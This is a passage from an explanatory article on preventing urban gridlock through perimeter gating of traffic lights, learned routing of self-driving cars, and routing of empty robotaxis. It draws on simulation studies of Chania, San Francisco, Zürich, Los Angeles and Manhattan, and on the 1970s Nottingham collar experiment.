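Here q is the number of vehicles per hour that the gates may admit, n is the number inside, n* is the target for n, and k counts signal cycles. The constant K_P sets how strongly q responds to a change in n, and K_I sets how strongly it responds to the difference between n and n*.

The run below uses the constants from their simulation (K_P = 10, K_I = 3, n* = 750) and made-up vehicle counts.

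| Cycle | Vehicles inside | Correction for change | Correction for distance from target | New entry limit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | – | – | 2,500 |
| 2 | 740 | −400 | +30 | 2,130 |
| 3 | 760 | −200 | −30 | 1,900 |
| 4 | 755 | +50 | −15 | 1,935 |
| 5 | 745 | +100 | +15 | 2,050 |
| 6 | 750 | −50 | 0 | 2,000 |

In the second cycle, the rule cuts entry sharply even though the district is still below its target, because the number of vehicles inside is rising fast. The rule doesn't require a demand forecast or a street map.

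But the controller can overreact for the same reason that learning agents can. If the gates are some distance away, vehicles already past them keep arriving after the controller has cut the flow. Keyvan-Ekbatani and colleagues therefore use smaller constants when the delay is longer. For a delay of three signal cycles, their design rules set both constants to a sixth of their values with no delay.

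### A simulated city center with and without gates

Keyvan-Ekbatani and colleagues tested the rule in Aimsun on a model of Chania, Greece. They put gates at seven junctions, three on the border of the city center and four farther out, the farthest about 900 meters away. The table gives averages over ten four-hour runs.

| | No gates | Gates adjusted every 90 s | Gates adjusted every 450 s |
|---|---|---|---|
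| Delay per kilometer | 314 s | 207 s | 193 s |
| Average speed | 9.6 km/h | 12.5 km/h | 13.1 km/h |
| Standard deviation of delay between runs | 84 s | 17 s | 11 s |

These figures cover the whole simulated network, including the queues at the gates, so the improvement already accounts for delay there. Traffic in the center flowed best with 500 to 800 vehicles, but in the run that the paper describes in detail, about 2,000 accumulated there without gates. Queues spilled back, gridlock formed, and the center recovered only as demand fell.

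The gates helped most in the worst runs. With adjustments every 90 seconds, they cut the delay from 421 to 214 seconds per kilometer in the worst run, but only from 187 to 180 in the best one. About 12,800 vehicles left the network with or without gates, so gating saved time in this test but did not increase the number of vehicles that arrived.

A newer simulation had less favorable results. Riehl, Künstler and colleagues (2026), in *Distributive Perimetral Queue Balancing Mechanisms*, modeled San Francisco's Financial District in SUMO, with three gated zones and more than 125,000 trips over 24 hours. Gating raised the average flow by about 13 percent and the average speed by about 16 percent. But the average queue at the boundary junctions grew by 5.7 percent, and the average time lost per trip barely changed. These whole-day averages may hide part of the benefit, because the gates restricted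 traffic mainly during the morning peak. Even so, higher speeds inside the gates are poor evidence that travelers arrive sooner.

### Controllers that learn from recorded traffic

Recent work replaces the fixed rule with controllers that learn from data. *Learning-Based Tracking Perimeter Control for Two-region Macroscopic Traffic Dynamics* (2025) deals with a city divided into two regions, and *A Multi-scale Perimeter Control and Route Guidance System for Large-scale Road Networks* (2025) combines gates with route advice.

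Rimoldi, Cenedese and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven generalized perimeter control*, apply data-enabled predictive control to a detailed SUMO simulation of Zürich. The controller forecasts traffic from past recordings instead of an explicit traffic model. It finds a weighted mix of recordings that matches the last few minutes of traffic and the signal settings under consideration, then applies the same weights to what happened next in those recordings. If half of Tuesday's record plus half of Thursday's fits, for example, the forecast is the average of what followed on those two days. The controller picks the settings that should bring each region closest to its best density while keeping it below the density at which it gridlocks. It then measures traffic again and repeats the calculation.

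The method can control lights anywhere in the city, which is useful because few cities have a signal at every entrance to a district. It still needs an estimate of upcoming demand. Rimoldi and colleagues also note that they estimate the best density, which the method targets, from traffic under the old signal settings, and that new settings may change it. They chose this approach over reinforcement learning partly because reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, while real traffic data are sparse and signals affect traffic only after a delay. Training in a simulator would require building a traffic model, which they wanted to avoid.

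### The queue outside

The main objection to gating is that it moves the queue to streets outside the gated area. The 1,950 vehicles waiting outside the example district would fill almost 14 kilometers of lane. If they block a ring road, they also delay drivers who were not going to enter the district.

In 1975 and 1976, Nottingham, England, tried using signals to hold back traffic. Some limited the flow of cars out of two residential areas, and others formed a partial "collar" around the center. According to *Nottingham zones and collar study results after surveys*, the main aim was to speed up buses by moving queues to places where buses could pass them, and the city also wanted to return inbound traffic to its August 1973 level.

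The Nottingham zones and collar experiment achieved little. Commercial Motor's *Bus scheme is failure* reports that buses saved less than a minute on average in rush hours and ran into delays elsewhere on their routes. Commercial Motor's *Commuters beat collar* (1978) adds that drivers set out earlier, ran red lights more often when green periods became shorter, and met serious delays farther back on the approach roads. *Nottingham zones and collar study overall assessment* records only limited changes in journey times, and the county ended the experiment after that assessment.

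This predated the feedback rule by decades and was not meant to prevent gridlock. The drivers' reactions are still relevant because simulations rarely include drivers who run red lights in protest. Field evidence for modern perimeter control is scarce. Riehl and colleagues know of only one city, Zürich, that has put even a preliminary version into practice.

Engineers have answered this objection in several ways. They can place gates farther out, on roads with room for a queue, as in Chania. *Multi-gated perimeter flow control for monocentric cities* (2024) includes the queue at each gate in the control problem, so that the controller can balance the queues against conditions inside the gates.

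Riehl and colleagues instead distribute the waiting among the gates. Their controller keeps the total green time for entering traffic constant but gives more of it to gates with longer queues. If three gates each have 30 percent green time and queues of 8, 10 and 12 cars, the new shares are 24, 30 and 36 percent. Compared with ordinary gating, the controller shortened the average queue by about 8 percent and cut the average time lost per trip by 2.4 percent.

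Most controllers also guarantee some green time at every gate, which limits the queues but weakens the protection. In the San Francisco study, the share of green time for entering traffic could vary between 20 and 50 percent, so the gates could never cut the flow by more than three-fifths. With the same limits, the example district would still receive 2,800 of its 7,000 vehicles an hour. It could then recover only if it held fewer than 5,200 vehicles when the restriction began, so the restriction has to begin early. Gates also cannot limit trips that start inside the district, such as those of cars leaving a parking garage.

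Drivers can also avoid the gates by entering through streets without them. Keyvan-Ekbatani and colleagues, whose simulated drivers in Chania could change routes, warn that this makes gating less effective. Vehicle agents would probably find the ungated streets too, since a gate slows traffic on its road.

Perimeter control is not worthwhile everywhere. In a feasibility study for Perth, the research center PATREC (2020) divided the metropolitan road network into 38 zones. Zones with little traffic had no clear tipping point and would gain less from perimeter control.

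### Steering some of the vehicles

Perimeter control regulates when vehicles enter but not which routes they take. A planner can also choose the routes of some vehicles, expecting the rest to respond selfishly. This is called Stackelberg routing, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first and the others react.

Other drivers' reactions can cancel the planner's effort. In a variant of Pigou's example, one road always takes 40 minutes and the other takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it. Selfish drivers put two-thirds of the traffic on the second road, and every trip takes 40 minutes. If the planner controls 20 percent of the vehicles and sends them all down the first road, other drivers take their places on the second, and travel times stay the same. The planner has no effect until it controls more than a third of the vehicles.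 With half of them, it can cut the average trip to 35 minutes, but trips still take 40 minutes for its own vehicles and 30 for everyone else.

Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, used reinforcement learning to train a central planner that routes self-driving cars among human drivers. The planner's goal is to keep the total number of cars in the system low. Their simulation divides roads into sections that can fill up, and an accident closes a lane about once every 100 minutes, for half an hour on average. The human drivers shift toward faster routes by the multiplicative-weights rule. Every minute, the planner observes how many cars are on each section and which lanes are closed, then divides the self-driving cars among the routes.

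In the main tests, the planner controlled 60 percent of the cars. On a small network and a larger one with four origin-destination pairs, the entrance queue grew throughout the six-hour test when all cars routed selfishly, but stayed stable with the learned planner. In a model of three freeway routes out of downtown Los Angeles, selfish drivers used the longest route too little, while the planner sent cars that way and shifted them again after accidents.

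Lazar and colleagues plot these gains as the number of cars over time and give no overall percentage. Keeping a queue stable instead of letting it grow matters more than saving a few seconds per trip, but this result is not evidence about gridlock, because the entrance queue has unlimited room and blocks no other road.

The study also varied the share of cars under the planner's control from 40 to 70 percent on the Los Angeles routes. At 40 and 50 percent, demand exceeded what the roads could carry even with the best routing, and the planner could only slow the growth of the queue. The self-driving cars in the model follow at a distance of one second instead of two, so a larger share of them also increases the capacity of the roads. The result therefore doesn't show that a planner needs to control 60 percent of the cars.

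The planner had to learn how to respond to changing traffic, because knowing the best steady pattern is not enough. If the roads start out congested, human drivers may stay in a bad equilibrium even when the self-driving cars take the routes that would be best in a good equilibrium. Training for each network setup took 40 million simulated minutes, or about 76 years, of traffic. The researchers note that the method may not scale to much larger networks.

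### Empty robotaxis

A robotaxi fleet adds trips with nobody on board. If more customers ride into the center than out of it, the surplus cars have to drive back empty. Zhang, Rossi and Pavone (2016) argue in *Routing Autonomous Vehicles in Congested Transportation Networks* that whether these trips cause congestion depends on how the operator routes them.

They proved that if all the customer trips fit within each road's capacity, the operator can always find routes for the empty cars that fit too. The main condition is that every part of the city has as much road capacity leading out as leading in. Suppose the roads across a district's boundary can carry 1,000 cars an hour each way, and each hour 800 customers ride in and 500 ride out. The 300 empty cars that must leave raise the outbound flow to 800, the same as the inbound flow, so they fit. The proof extends this argument to every possible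 boundary at once. If some empty cars could not get through, full roads would separate them from where they were needed, and those roads would have less capacity in one direction than in the other, which the condition rules out.

The theorem also assumes steady, known demand and one customer party per car, and it leaves out spillback and junction delays. It does not apply to a city whose customer trips already overload the roads. Under the theorem's assumptions, "no added congestion" means every road stays within its capacity.

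Zhang and colleagues used about 17,000 taxi trips on a model of Manhattan to test how much the symmetry condition matters. Adding the empty trips made customers' trips 2.12 percent longer. When they halved the capacity of all northbound avenues, the increase was only 4.12 percent.

They then simulated 7,000 robotaxis serving about 55,000 requests over two hours. One version sent empty cars only where roads had spare capacity, while the other ignored traffic when deciding where to send them.

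| | Routing by spare capacity | Ignoring traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cars on the move, on average | 204 | 1,489 |
| Trips completed | 49,585 | 42,219 |
| Average wait | 164 s | 406 s |
| Average ride, completed trips | 265 s | 275 s |

The average ride shows little of the difference because it covers only completed trips. Much of the gain probably came from sending fewer empty cars, not only from better routes.

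### What each approach requires

| | Perimeter control | Steering some vehicles | Coordinating empty trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | vehicles inside; ideally queues at gates | cars on every road section; closed lanes | spare capacity of each road; positions of cars and customers |
| Authority | control of traffic lights | control of enough vehicles' routes | control of one fleet |
| Consent | none from vehicle operators | operators must accept slower trips for some cars | the operator's own decision |

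Perimeter control requires the least from vehicle operators and also works on human drivers, but it depends on accurate vehicle counts. If detectors miss a fifth of the vehicles in Chania's center, a controller aiming for 750 would let in about 940, well above the best range. *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (Tsitsokas, Kouvelas and Geroliminis, 2022), which combines gates with lights that respond to local queues, assumes perfect knowledge of the number of vehicles in each region. Keyvan-Ekbatani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gating can work with detectors on only some of the roads. Balancing the queues takes more equipment, and the San Francisco simulation used 131 detectors for queues alone.

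Steering vehicles requires far more data than limiting entry, and it requires the cooperation of fleet owners. Lazar and colleagues assume that a city could reach an agreement with the owners, perhaps through tolls that vary by road and time. The owners would want something in return, since the planner often gives their cars the slower route. It is easier to get owners to agree to coordinate empty trips, because their own customers wait less.

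If the controller for the gates fails, the lights can return to their fixed schedule, which leaves the district as exposed to gridlock as it was before gating. A power cut is worse because it disables the gates while also slowing traffic inside the district by knocking out the signals there. If a central route planner fails, cars that can choose their own routes would return to selfish routing, while cars that wait for instructions would stop in the road, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.
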